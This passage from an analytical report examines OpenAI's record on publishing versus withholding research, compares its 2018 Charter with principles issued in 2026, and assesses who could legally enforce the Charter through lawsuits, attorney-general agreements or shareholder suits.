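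In October 2025 OpenAI followed up with open-weight versions that companies can use to sort harmful content from harmless. It has not released its strongest models with open weights. In November 2026 the five newest entries on OpenAI's list of releases, including GPT-6.1 Sol and a new image generator, were all products that run on its own computers.

### What the transparency index measures

An annual index led by researchers at Stanford is a better measure of openness than the number of papers OpenAI publishes, since a company can publish plenty about minor projects and nothing about its main one. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models, awarding one point for each adequate disclosure. OpenAI scored 48 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Among the six companies graded every year,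 OpenAI fell from second place to fifth.

Some of the drop comes from a harder test. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 questions in 2025 and left only nine unchanged, and the average score fell too. OpenAI's fall in the ranking is better evidence of reduced disclosure, because its competitors faced the same new questions. Anthropic, which OpenAI had beaten in 2023, now disclosed almost everything OpenAI did and much more. Even so, all five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum ranked in the middle. The researchers suspected that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

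The scores on individual questions are better evidence of motive than the total. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI earned a point on one of the first 29 questions, which cover training data and computing. It earned that point for naming the program that collects web pages and telling website owners how to block it.

Safety could explain some of the missing 28. The exact amount of computing OpenAI used and the way it filtered its data might help a hostile group train a strong model. But the researchers also asked what OpenAI pays the people who write its training examples and how much water it used. Those answers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, though rivals, journalists, unions, and the authors and publishers suing OpenAI over copyright could learn something from them. The lawsuits may give OpenAI a respectable legal reason not to list its data sources, but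 the Charter's reason for publishing less was safety and security.

### Whether OpenAI shares more safety research

OpenAI has increased its safety reporting. It now issues most major models with a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. It published three in 2023 and more than a dozen in 2025, counting short addenda. Much of the increase comes from OpenAI releasing more products. But it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying the model was not at the frontier, and it published the card for its Deep Research tool more than three weeks after launch.

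Some of this reporting has been unflattering or inconvenient for a company that sells to banks and governments. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A few days earlier, OpenAI had admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to the Hugging Face attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

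Safety test results and incident reports are harder to check than research papers. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish the results of their safety tests without the details others would need to repeat them. OpenAI chooses which incidents to write up, so readers can learn a lot about those failures but cannot work out how often its models fail.

### Research that OpenAI reportedly held back

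OpenAI expected three kinds of research to become more important to share, including policy research, but some of its policy researchers have complained about restrictions on publishing. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, wrote when he left in October 2024 that reviewers now looked at OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits, and had helped to write OpenAI's rules, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

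Wired made a more serious allegation in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter: OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research on AI's potential harms, such as to jobs, and preferred favourable findings. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left that September after telling colleagues that the economic research team was drifting from rigorous analysis towards advocacy for the company.

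OpenAI responded that the team does rigorous work that helps the public understand both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. After Cunningham's departure, Jason Kwon told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was an actor in the world as well as a research institution, it should build solutions to the problems it studied. He has a point, since a company that merely announced that its product would destroy jobs would also deserve criticism. But his argument does not explain why building solutions should delay publishing the findings, which governments would need to build their own solutions.

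OpenAI has not suppressed every unwelcome result. In September 2025 it published a study that compared leading models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations and reported that Anthropic's Claude did best among the models. But that study measured what models can do, and the complaint is about research on what happens to workers. Outsiders cannot count papers that OpenAI never published, so the allegation depends on the people who were there. Several of them agree, and Cunningham put his view in writing to his colleagues.

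### The pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published something it had good commercial reasons to keep. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure how well it predicts with log-perplexity, which is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

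OpenAI disclosed the scores of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and of an internal model it had not released. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Their co-author Cunningham, an economist now at METR, had left OpenAI over what it was willing to publish.

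Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He published them anyway because he thought it more urgent for the industry to agree on shared safety measures. This is close to the Charter's forecast that sharing standards research would become more important. It also reverses the decision on GPT-4, because this time OpenAI gave safety more weight than competition.

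Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called OpenAI's disclosure "great and rare transparency". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, thanked the company and noted that Anthropic had not shared as much. Mowshowitz also thanked OpenAI, but pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this scale, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. He attributed nearly all of GPT-5.2's progress to later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the recent acceleration might partly be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI had conceded that its test text was small.

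The disclosure helped OpenAI's competitors less than a real research paper would have, because it showed how quickly OpenAI's models improved but not how OpenAI improved them. A chart of accelerating progress could also help a company that is preparing to sell shares. Still, OpenAI did not have to publish the figures, and other laboratories would have gained more from its silence than the public would.

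### The withheld cryptographic findings

Two weeks later OpenAI made the opposite decision. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while they were testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

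This decision fits the Charter's reason for publishing less better than any other since 2018. An attacker could use the methods directly and harm everyone who relies on the affected systems. Competition explains very little of the decision. OpenAI gains no advantage over Anthropic by hiding something that Anthropic has also found, and would presumably have liked the credit for a major mathematical discovery.

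Anthropic had handled a less dangerous case differently that summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. By publishing when nobody was exposed and holding back when many people were, Anthropic applied the test that OpenAI set out in the Charter.

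Secrecy is harder to justify for the dates. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check that without dates. An attacker might learn from an exact timeline which models to try or how much effort the work took, but a rough one would reveal much less. The US government also has an interest in both exploiting and fixing the flaws, because its intelligence agencies break codes as well as protect them. But it has publicly urged everyone to abandon the older cryptography, which it would not do if it mainly wanted to exploit the flaws.

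The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They use it to defend testing their models, but if others will find the same weaknesses, withholding the methods only gives people time to replace the old systems. Many organisations will take longer to do that than OpenAI. The two companies have not said whether they will publish the methods once the danger has passed.

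## Whether the principles of 2026 replace the Charter

Altman did not mention the Charter when he published five new principles for OpenAI on 26 April 2026, so readers have to work out whether he meant to add to it or replace it. He also wrote nothing about when the company should share or withhold its research, so anyone who wants to know OpenAI's general policy on that still has to read the Charter.

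The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman introduced them as "the principles that guide our work". OpenAI describes the Charter similarly, as the principles it uses to carry out its mission.

### The two texts side by side

| The Charter, 2018 | The principles of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same mission, with no definition of AGI | Kept |
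| Count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others achieve it | Nothing | Missing |
| Use influence over AGI for the benefit of all | Put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible | Reworded |
| Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity | Minimise harm, from catastrophes to "local harms" | Reworded, wider |
| Avoid enabling undue concentration of power | "Resist" AI's potential to concentrate power | Reworded |
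| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Nothing | Missing |
| Minimise conflicts of interest | Nothing | Missing |
| Do the research required to make AGI safe | Make safe systems and do "great work on technical alignment" | Reworded, weaker |
| Get the AI community to adopt safety research | Work with other companies on new risks | Reworded, vaguer |
| Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI, and assist it | Collaborate with "other AGI efforts" in some periods | Missing |
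| Be on the cutting edge of AI | Build huge amounts of computing infrastructure | Argument missing |
| Lead in areas that fit the mission and expertise | Build products that help people achieve their goals | Reworded, wider |
| Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Work with companies, governments and society | Reworded |
| Provide public goods, including some research | Help secure open-source software and critical infrastructure | Mostly missing |
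| Nothing | Give users as much autonomy as OpenAI reasonably can | New |
| Nothing | Governments may need new economic models | New |
| Nothing | Society must adjust to each new level of AI | New |
| Nothing | OpenAI may change its positions, and will explain when it changes its principles | New |

Most of the Charter promises missing from the 2026 principles committed OpenAI to putting others' interests ahead of its own. The exception is the argument for being on the cutting edge, which OpenAI hardly needs to make now that its intention to stay there is clear. The gaps could matter in practice. For example, an employee worried about a contract with a company that Altman partly owns could quote the Charter's sentence on conflicts of interest, but the 2026 principles have no equivalent.

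Without the fiduciary duty, OpenAI also sounds more like its rivals. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a law professor's report for the AI Now Institute, opens by quoting the public commitments of three companies. The OpenAI quotation is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The quotations from Google DeepMind and Anthropic are about building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Of the three companies, only OpenAI described a duty as well as a goal.

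Altman adds a rule that is more useful than anything in the Charter about uncertain harms. When OpenAI doesn't know how much harm a system could do, it will err on the side of caution and relax its restrictions as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. In the same post, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but if OpenAI follows the rule, it will often restrict systems that turn out to be less harmful than it feared.

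His approach to resilience shifts some of the work of safety from OpenAI to the rest of society. His example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, and he argues that society needs defences that work against any pathogen. He is right that OpenAI cannot provide these alone, since someone could use another company's model. But when a whole society is responsible for a safeguard, it is hard to hold any one party accountable if it is missing.

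Adaptability is the biggest departure from the Charter, which has no provision for being changed. Altman wants OpenAI to be ready to update its positions as it learns more, and the only principle he is "quite confident" will stay important is universal prosperity. Being ready to update makes sense for beliefs about how AI will develop, but much less for promises to other people. A doctor should stop prescribing a drug when she learns it doesn't work, but if she felt equally free to change her mind about keeping patients' secrets, they would tell her less. Similarly, the stop-and-assist clause was valuable only if OpenAI would honour it even when that was inconvenient.

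### How often each text mentions AGI

Journalists quickly noticed that Altman hardly used the term AGI in the new principles. Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years*, which drew on a Business Insider comparison, reported that the term appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in the new principles. Both counts are correct, and because the new text is more than twice as long, the term's frequency fell even more than the counts suggest. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) concluded that OpenAI was "less concerned" with AGI than before.

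The count is weak evidence for that. Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki used the term six times in a post of similar length about OpenAI's plans. A better explanation is that OpenAI wrote the Charter about a technology that did not exist, while Altman also had to write about products that hundreds of millions of people were using. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) made a similar point, but its headline is wrong because Altman repeated the mission unchanged.

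Altman's principles are about AI instead of AGI, which has one clear advantage for the public. OpenAI attached several of the Charter's promises to AGI, so it can reply that they do not apply yet, but it cannot use that excuse for Altman's principles.

### Promises, needs and hopes

In the Charter, OpenAI used "we commit" or "we are committed" five times. In the principles of 2026, Altman used the phrase once, to commit OpenAI to "doing our part to make the future better than the past". It would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken that commitment.

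He relied much more on "we need", which appears seven times in his text, counting one "we also need", and never in the Charter. He wrote, for example, that OpenAI needs to make safe systems and ensure that democratic processes play a part in key decisions. Someone who says they need to do something acknowledges that it matters but does not commit to doing it.

It is also unclear whom Altman means by "we". He must mean all of society when he writes that "we need a society-wide approach" to pathogens. When he writes that "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure", he could mean OpenAI, its industry or the country, though he goes on to defend OpenAI's own spending. Other sentences are plainly advice or hope, which OpenAI cannot break as it could a promise. For example, Altman writes that governments "may need to consider new economic models" and that OpenAI wants "a future where everyone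 can have an excellent life".

Altman uses the firmest wording, "we will", for four promises: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, work with others on new risks, make significant use of "our Foundation's resources" for that work, and be transparent about changes to its principles. The promise about the Foundation's resources is awkward because the OpenAI Foundation controls the company. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, but he has only one of eleven votes on how it spends its money.

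The Charter is loosely worded in places too, including its sentence on fiduciary duty, but it makes more definite promises than the 2026 principles, so OpenAI's conduct is easier to check against it.

### The mission statement in the tax filings

Altman did not change the mission, but OpenAI's nonprofit has described it in several ways since 2016. American charities file a yearly tax return that includes a short statement of their mission, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists nine returns, for 2016 to 2024. The table follows *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (2026), in which the programmer Simon Willison collected and compared the statements.

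| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | To benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; to help the world build safe AI; to spread its benefits widely and evenly; to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2018, 2019 | Dropped the words on openly sharing plans and on building AI as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
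| 2021 | Changed helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it itself |
| 2022, 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The mission statement has therefore had six versions and five changes. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, counted the first version as a change. She also wrote that "safely" was in every earlier return. The word was in only two, although all the returns before 2024 mentioned safe AI in some form.

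The 2024 statement is nearly identical to the mission in the Charter. From 2018 to 2023, OpenAI gave the public one version of its mission and the tax authority another, and the 2024 change made the two match. That change still removed a good deal from the tax returns, including the goal of spreading benefits *evenly*, which OpenAI had left out of the Charter. Altman wrote in 2026 that key decisions about AI should follow "egalitarian principles", but he did not promise an equal share of the benefits.

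Dropping the phrase about financial return made the statement more accurate. The phrase fitted the nonprofit itself, whose revenue in 2022 was $44,485, but it was misleading about an organisation whose subsidiary had taken billions from investors. OpenAI still used it in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, about six weeks before the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

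The removal of "safely" is harder to defend. In an essay carried by Claims Journal (2026), Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, wrote that he noticed it while reviewing the 2024 return, which Altman had signed on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization. Ebrahim argued that the change showed OpenAI putting profits above safety, and that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission did not mention it. *OpenAI Report Card* accused the company of having "quietly dropped" safety.

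OpenAI explained, as Gioino quotes it, that it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it mainly "by attempting to build safe AGI". On this account, safety is a means to the mission and need not be part of it. The argument holds for catastrophes, since AGI that caused one would not benefit humanity. But "safely" also covered smaller harms, and a company can more easily argue that these are worth the benefits when its mission mentions only benefits. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still refers, further down, to AI that "safely benefits humanity" when describing why the nonprofit set up its Safety and Security Committee.

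### A replacement or a supplement

The main evidence that the 2026 principles have replaced the Charter is that OpenAI now cites them instead. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI wrote that "five core principles" guide its work, listed Altman's five and left out the Charter. A legislator who read only that page would not learn that OpenAI had promised to help a rival or to put humanity before its investors.

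There is also evidence that the Charter still applies. OpenAI publishes it unaltered, with no note that it is out of date, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 2025 settlement with the attorneys general requires OpenAI to keep publishing it. In the Charter, OpenAI also expects the document to guide the company "throughout" the development of AGI, which OpenAI does not claim to have finished. Lévesque was still quoting the fiduciary duty as OpenAI's position in November 2026, but she had last checked the Charter page in October 2025, before Altman wrote his principles.

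The new text also depends on the Charter in places. Altman repeated the mission without defining AGI, so readers have to look to the Charter for the definition. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* noted that the post carries Altman's name, as if it were a personal mission statement, whereas no individual signed the Charter. This difference mattered less after June, when OpenAI adopted the five principles in its own name.

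The two texts are mostly compatible. OpenAI can owe a duty to humanity and also want universal prosperity, and leaving a promise out of a new document does not cancel it. They conflict over the stop-and-assist clause, because Altman had argued earlier that April that nobody should have the power AGI would bring. If a careful rival came close to AGI now, OpenAI would probably act on Altman's view rather than the Charter's.

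On balance, the 2026 principles have replaced the Charter as OpenAI's explanation of what it does, but OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter's promises. This suits the company, which can cite the Charter on its duty to humanity and the newer principles on its plans.

### The promise to explain changes

Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Its earlier record on such openness was poor. In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced all six core values on its careers page, such as "thoughtful" and "collaborative", with five new ones that put more emphasis on AGI. Matsakis (2023) reports in *OpenAI has quietly changed its 'core values'* that the company did not announce the change. Those values were for staff and were less important than the Charter, but outsiders learned of the change only because an archive had kept the old page.

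The April 2026 post made it much clearer when OpenAI's stated principles changed, since it was public, dated and signed. It did a poor job of showing how they changed, because Altman did not list what he had left out, and a reader who had never seen the Charter would not know that anything was missing. He gave the general reason that the future is unpredictable, and used GPT-2 to explain how OpenAI came to release models step by step. He gave no reason for omitting the fiduciary duty or the promise about conflicts of interest.

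Altman presented the largest revision of OpenAI's principles since 2018 without explaining it. That was odd, even if the promise can be read strictly as covering only changes after 26 April.

On 8 June, six weeks after the five principles appeared, Altman and Pachocki announced three goals and a "first commitment" to build AI in service of humanity. They did not mention the Charter or the principles. The commitment is the closest OpenAI has come in 2026 to restating its primary duty to humanity, but it does not rank humanity above investors. OpenAI could fairly reply that the announcement set out plans, not operating principles.

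OpenAI explained itself better in November. Altman and Brockman described a "core belief" that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control, and explained why this led them to favour limits on superintelligence, which Altman had not proposed in April. OpenAI could clear up most of the remaining doubt by listing on the Charter page which of the Charter's promises still apply.

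## Whether anyone can enforce the Charter

Even if OpenAI listed which of the Charter's promises still apply, someone would need a legal right to hold the company to them. Companies publish statements of values all the time, and courts mostly treat them as opinion or advertising. A published statement can still bind the company that wrote it in six main ways:

| Route | Who could sue | How well the Charter fits |
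|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who gave OpenAI something in return for the promise | Badly, because OpenAI addressed the Charter to everyone and asked for nothing back |
| Charitable trust | Attorneys general, the charity's own directors and officers, and some donors | Only for gifts made on the Charter's terms |
| Certificate of incorporation | Attorneys general for the nonprofit, shareholders for the PBC | The mission is in the PBC's certificate, but the Charter is not |
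| Directors' duties | Attorneys general for the nonprofit, large shareholders for the PBC | Only as evidence of what the mission requires |
| Consumer protection law | Attorneys general, federal regulators, and customers who lost money | Only if a promise misled people |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator | Best, because California and Delaware both included the Charter in their terms in 2025 |

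Under the capped-profit company's operating agreement, as Not For Private Gain quoted it in 2025, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Only investors and employees signed that contract, so the public could not enforce it. OpenAI did not include that wording in the PBC's certificate.

### Musk's claim of a founding agreement

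Elon Musk has gone further than any other private person in trying to enforce OpenAI's early promises. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco Superior Court for breaking what he called the "Founding Agreement". He said it required them to develop AGI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit and share the technology openly. Nobody had signed a document with that name, so Musk put the agreement together from the founders' emails and the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI answered that it had never existed.

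The Charter was of little use to Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI published it in April 2018, and by the company's account his direct donations had stopped in 2017, so he could not have given the money in exchange for it. He replied "Sounds fine" to the draft, but that shows only that he did not object to it. The Charter also omitted the two promises he most wanted to enforce, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would open-source its technology.

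Musk also asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. No judge considered the question. On 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, Musk withdrew the case without giving a reason. He kept the right to sue again and did so in federal court on 5 August.

### The federal case

Musk made far more claims the second time. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleged breach of contract, fraud and antitrust violations, among other things. By trial, he was pursuing claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

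A charitable trust doesn't require a bargain. Suppose a woman gives a town $1 million to run a free library, and the town spends it on a casino. She doesn't have to show that the town promised her anything in return, only that she gave the money for a library and the town accepted it on that basis. Musk argued that he had given money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the public, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business.

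A donor does not automatically have the right to sue over such a breach. California law gives that right to the charity's officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk's lawyers listed as remedies selling off assets, giving up profits, appointing a receiver and removing the people responsible. They called these the ordinary response when trustees betray the public.

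In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Fortune (2025) reported that she expected the whole case to depend on whether Musk's gifts, which it put at about $45 million, had created a charitable trust. She considered that question a toss-up, which isn't enough to justify an order stopping a company before trial. But she offered an early trial on the main claims, and Musk's lawyer told Law360 that he would accept (*Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

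California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit that spring, apparently in part because of Musk's own $97 billion bid for OpenAI. According to *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer replied that Bonta had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

### The former employees' brief

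In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge to consider a brief opposing the conversion. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had pointed to that control when recruiting people. They also argued that a company answering to shareholders would have little reason to honour the stop-and-assist clause.

The former employees were in a good position to describe what staff believed when they joined, and their account fits other evidence that people inside OpenAI took the Charter seriously. But such a brief only informs the judge and creates no rights for the people who file it.

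It isn't clear that employees could have won a case of their own. An employee could argue that she had turned down a better-paid job because of the Charter, and that OpenAI should compensate her for breaking it. She would have to point to a promise clear enough to rely on, and OpenAI had hedged even the stop-and-assist clause. If she won, a court would probably award her money and leave OpenAI free to drop the clause.

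### The trial and the time limit

In October 2025, OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the charitable-trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to bring it and that there was no trust for him to enforce (OpenAI, 2025). The claim still went to trial in the spring of 2026. Jurors in Oakland heard three weeks of testimony about OpenAI's early days, its board's attempt to fire Altman, and a journal in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

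None of this affected the verdict. Musk had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. He sued on 5 August 2024, so he needed a breach that happened, or that he could first have discovered, after 5 August 2021. OpenAI said he was years too late, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the company had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

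On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree with OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They returned while Gonzalez Rogers was hearing evidence about remedies from Musk's damages expert, who had attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Because the jury was only advisory, she could have rejected its verdict, but she accepted it and said that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, according to The Decoder (2026).

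OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Musk's lawyer Steven Molo replied that the jurors had made no finding on the charitable trust. Molo's description was more accurate, because the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. But they had to reject Musk's account of when the breach happened and when he could have known about it, which was a large part of his story.

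Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The appeal judges would look mainly at Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, because an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). If they disagreed with her about the time limit, they could send the case back for a decision on whether OpenAI had broken a trust.

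Even if Musk won completely, the ruling might do nothing to enforce the Charter. The court would be deciding what purposes he attached to his gifts, and he made nearly all of them before the Charter existed. A donor who gave after April 2018, with a letter saying the money was for work under the Charter's principles, would have a much better case, but no such donor has come forward.

Suing OpenAI is also risky. In April 2025, OpenAI countersued Musk, calling his bid for the company fake and asking the court to bar him from "further unlawful and unfair action" (OpenAI, 2025). Most people who care about the Charter could not afford to fight back, as Musk can.

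### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, does not need to have donated to OpenAI to sue it, because she acts for the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) noted that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". Jennings can therefore act for humanity, which cannot itself sue.

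Attorneys general also have more time to sue. California gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, ten years to bring a charitable-trust case against a nonprofit or its directors. Counting from the same dates that made Musk's suit too late, Bonta could sue over the 2019 restructuring until 2029.

The attorneys general seldom use these powers on a company like OpenAI. Jennings's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025) that the state does not often intervene at this level and that, when it does, the case usually involves a nonprofit hospital. Jennings spent more than a year reviewing the recapitalization, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In October 2025 both attorneys general conditionally agreed not to object to it.

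One condition in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A lawyer in Delaware Attorney General Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to a Financial Times report quoted by Not For Private Gain.

| | California | Delaware |
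|---|---|---|
| Form | Agreement signed by both sides | Statement of no objection, based on OpenAI's commitments |
| The Charter | The PBC will publish it; it describes the principles the PBC will use | The PBC's mission will include "using the principles" in it |
| Advance notice | 21 days, for four kinds of change | For "significant changes in corporate governance" |
| Where disputes go | San Francisco Superior Court | Not stated in the announcement; probably Delaware's Court of Chancery |

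In California, OpenAI plainly promised to publish the Charter, but it mentioned using the principles only in a description of what the Charter is. A company lawyer could argue that OpenAI keeps this promise as long as the page stays online, even if the company never uses the principles. Bonta could reply that bargaining over a web page alone would have been pointless, and that he relied on the words "will use", a statement about the future, when he agreed not to object. Bonta has the better argument, but he would still have to win the dispute. Delaware's announcement is clearer because it describes the commitment as one to use the principles.

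OpenAI's agreement with California has several terms that make it stronger than a press release. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. If Bonta needs experts to review a major change, the Foundation pays for them.

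### Gaps in the protection

Under the memorandum, OpenAI could edit its Charter without telling Bonta or asking the Foundation. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a move of either headquarters out of California, or certain changes to the "PBC Delaware charter". That document is the PBC's certificate of incorporation, not the OpenAI Charter. The PBC also needs the Foundation's approval for some changes, such as rewriting its governance guidelines or its stated public benefit. Neither list includes changes to the OpenAI Charter.

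Not For Private Gain welcomed the renewed commitment to the Charter, but said the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate. That slightly understates the legal force of the memorandum, a signed agreement that Bonta can take to court. But he made it with the nonprofit, which promised what the PBC would do, so he would probably have to enforce it through the Foundation, which controls the PBC. Putting the clause in the certificate would bind the PBC directly and let shareholders rely on it too.

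OpenAI and Bonta also agreed that the memorandum's terms apply only to them, so the public cannot enforce it and can only ask him to act. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust*, which a coalition of charities and labour groups sent him in 2025, argued that he was "authorized and required" to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. According to the Economic Security Project, members of the same campaign asked him in 2026 to revisit the memorandum before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Attorneys general have wide discretion over which cases to bring, and the two involved here are elected, so a successor could decide not to act on the Charter without breaking any rule.

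### Who can sue the PBC

OpenAI describes its public benefit corporation as "required to advance its stated mission", but someone who thinks it isn't doing so will find it hard to challenge it in court. Delaware law gives the people the corporation is supposed to benefit no right to sue its directors. Only shareholders can sue, which rules out a ChatGPT user or an AI safety charity that owns no shares. Until OpenAI lists its shares, shareholders need 2% of them to bring a case, so Brockman, with about 3.5%, could do so on his own.

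A shareholder who qualifies still has a hard case to prove. The directors meet their legal duty if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the decision, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve, so an honest but poor balance passes. Delaware law also shields disinterested directors from paying damages for getting the balance wrong, so the shareholder could expect at most an order telling the company to do something differently.

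In a shareholder suit over whether the directors had weighed OpenAI's mission, the Charter would serve only as evidence. A shareholder could argue that the directors had published the principles they would use, then ignored them, and so had not really weighed the mission. The argument is reasonable, but the directors could respond with minutes of a meeting where they discussed the mission in terms other than the Charter's.

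Attorney General Bonta or Jennings could also sue the Foundation's directors for failing in their duty if the Foundation's board kept PBC directors in office who were plainly undermining the mission. A court would have to find the board's supervision disloyal or careless, not just unwise, and most of the same people sit on both boards.

### If OpenAI deleted the stop-and-assist clause

Suppose that one Monday OpenAI takes the stop-and-assist clause off the Charter page and leaves the rest of the text alone.

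| Who might object | Where | What they could get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival such as Anthropic | State court | Probably nothing | OpenAI never made an agreement with it, and offered only to work one out later |
| A ChatGPT subscriber | State court | A refund at most | She must have lost money because she believed the clause |
| A former employee | State court | Compensation | She must have relied on a clear promise |
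| A shareholder with 2% | Delaware's Court of Chancery | An order to reconsider | Most shareholders would be glad to see the clause go |
| The Foundation's board | No court needed | New PBC directors, who could restore the clause | Nine of its eleven members also sit on the PBC's board |
| Delaware's attorney general | Delaware's Court of Chancery | An order to restore the clause | She must show that OpenAI broke a condition of her approval |
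| California's attorney general | San Francisco Superior Court | An order to restore the clause | OpenAI could dispute which version it must publish |

OpenAI must publish the Charter "as published at" a particular web address, and California's case would depend on what that phrase means. OpenAI could argue that it means whatever text is on the page at any given time, which would make the shorter version the current Charter, while Bonta could argue that it means the text that was there when he signed on 27 October 2025.

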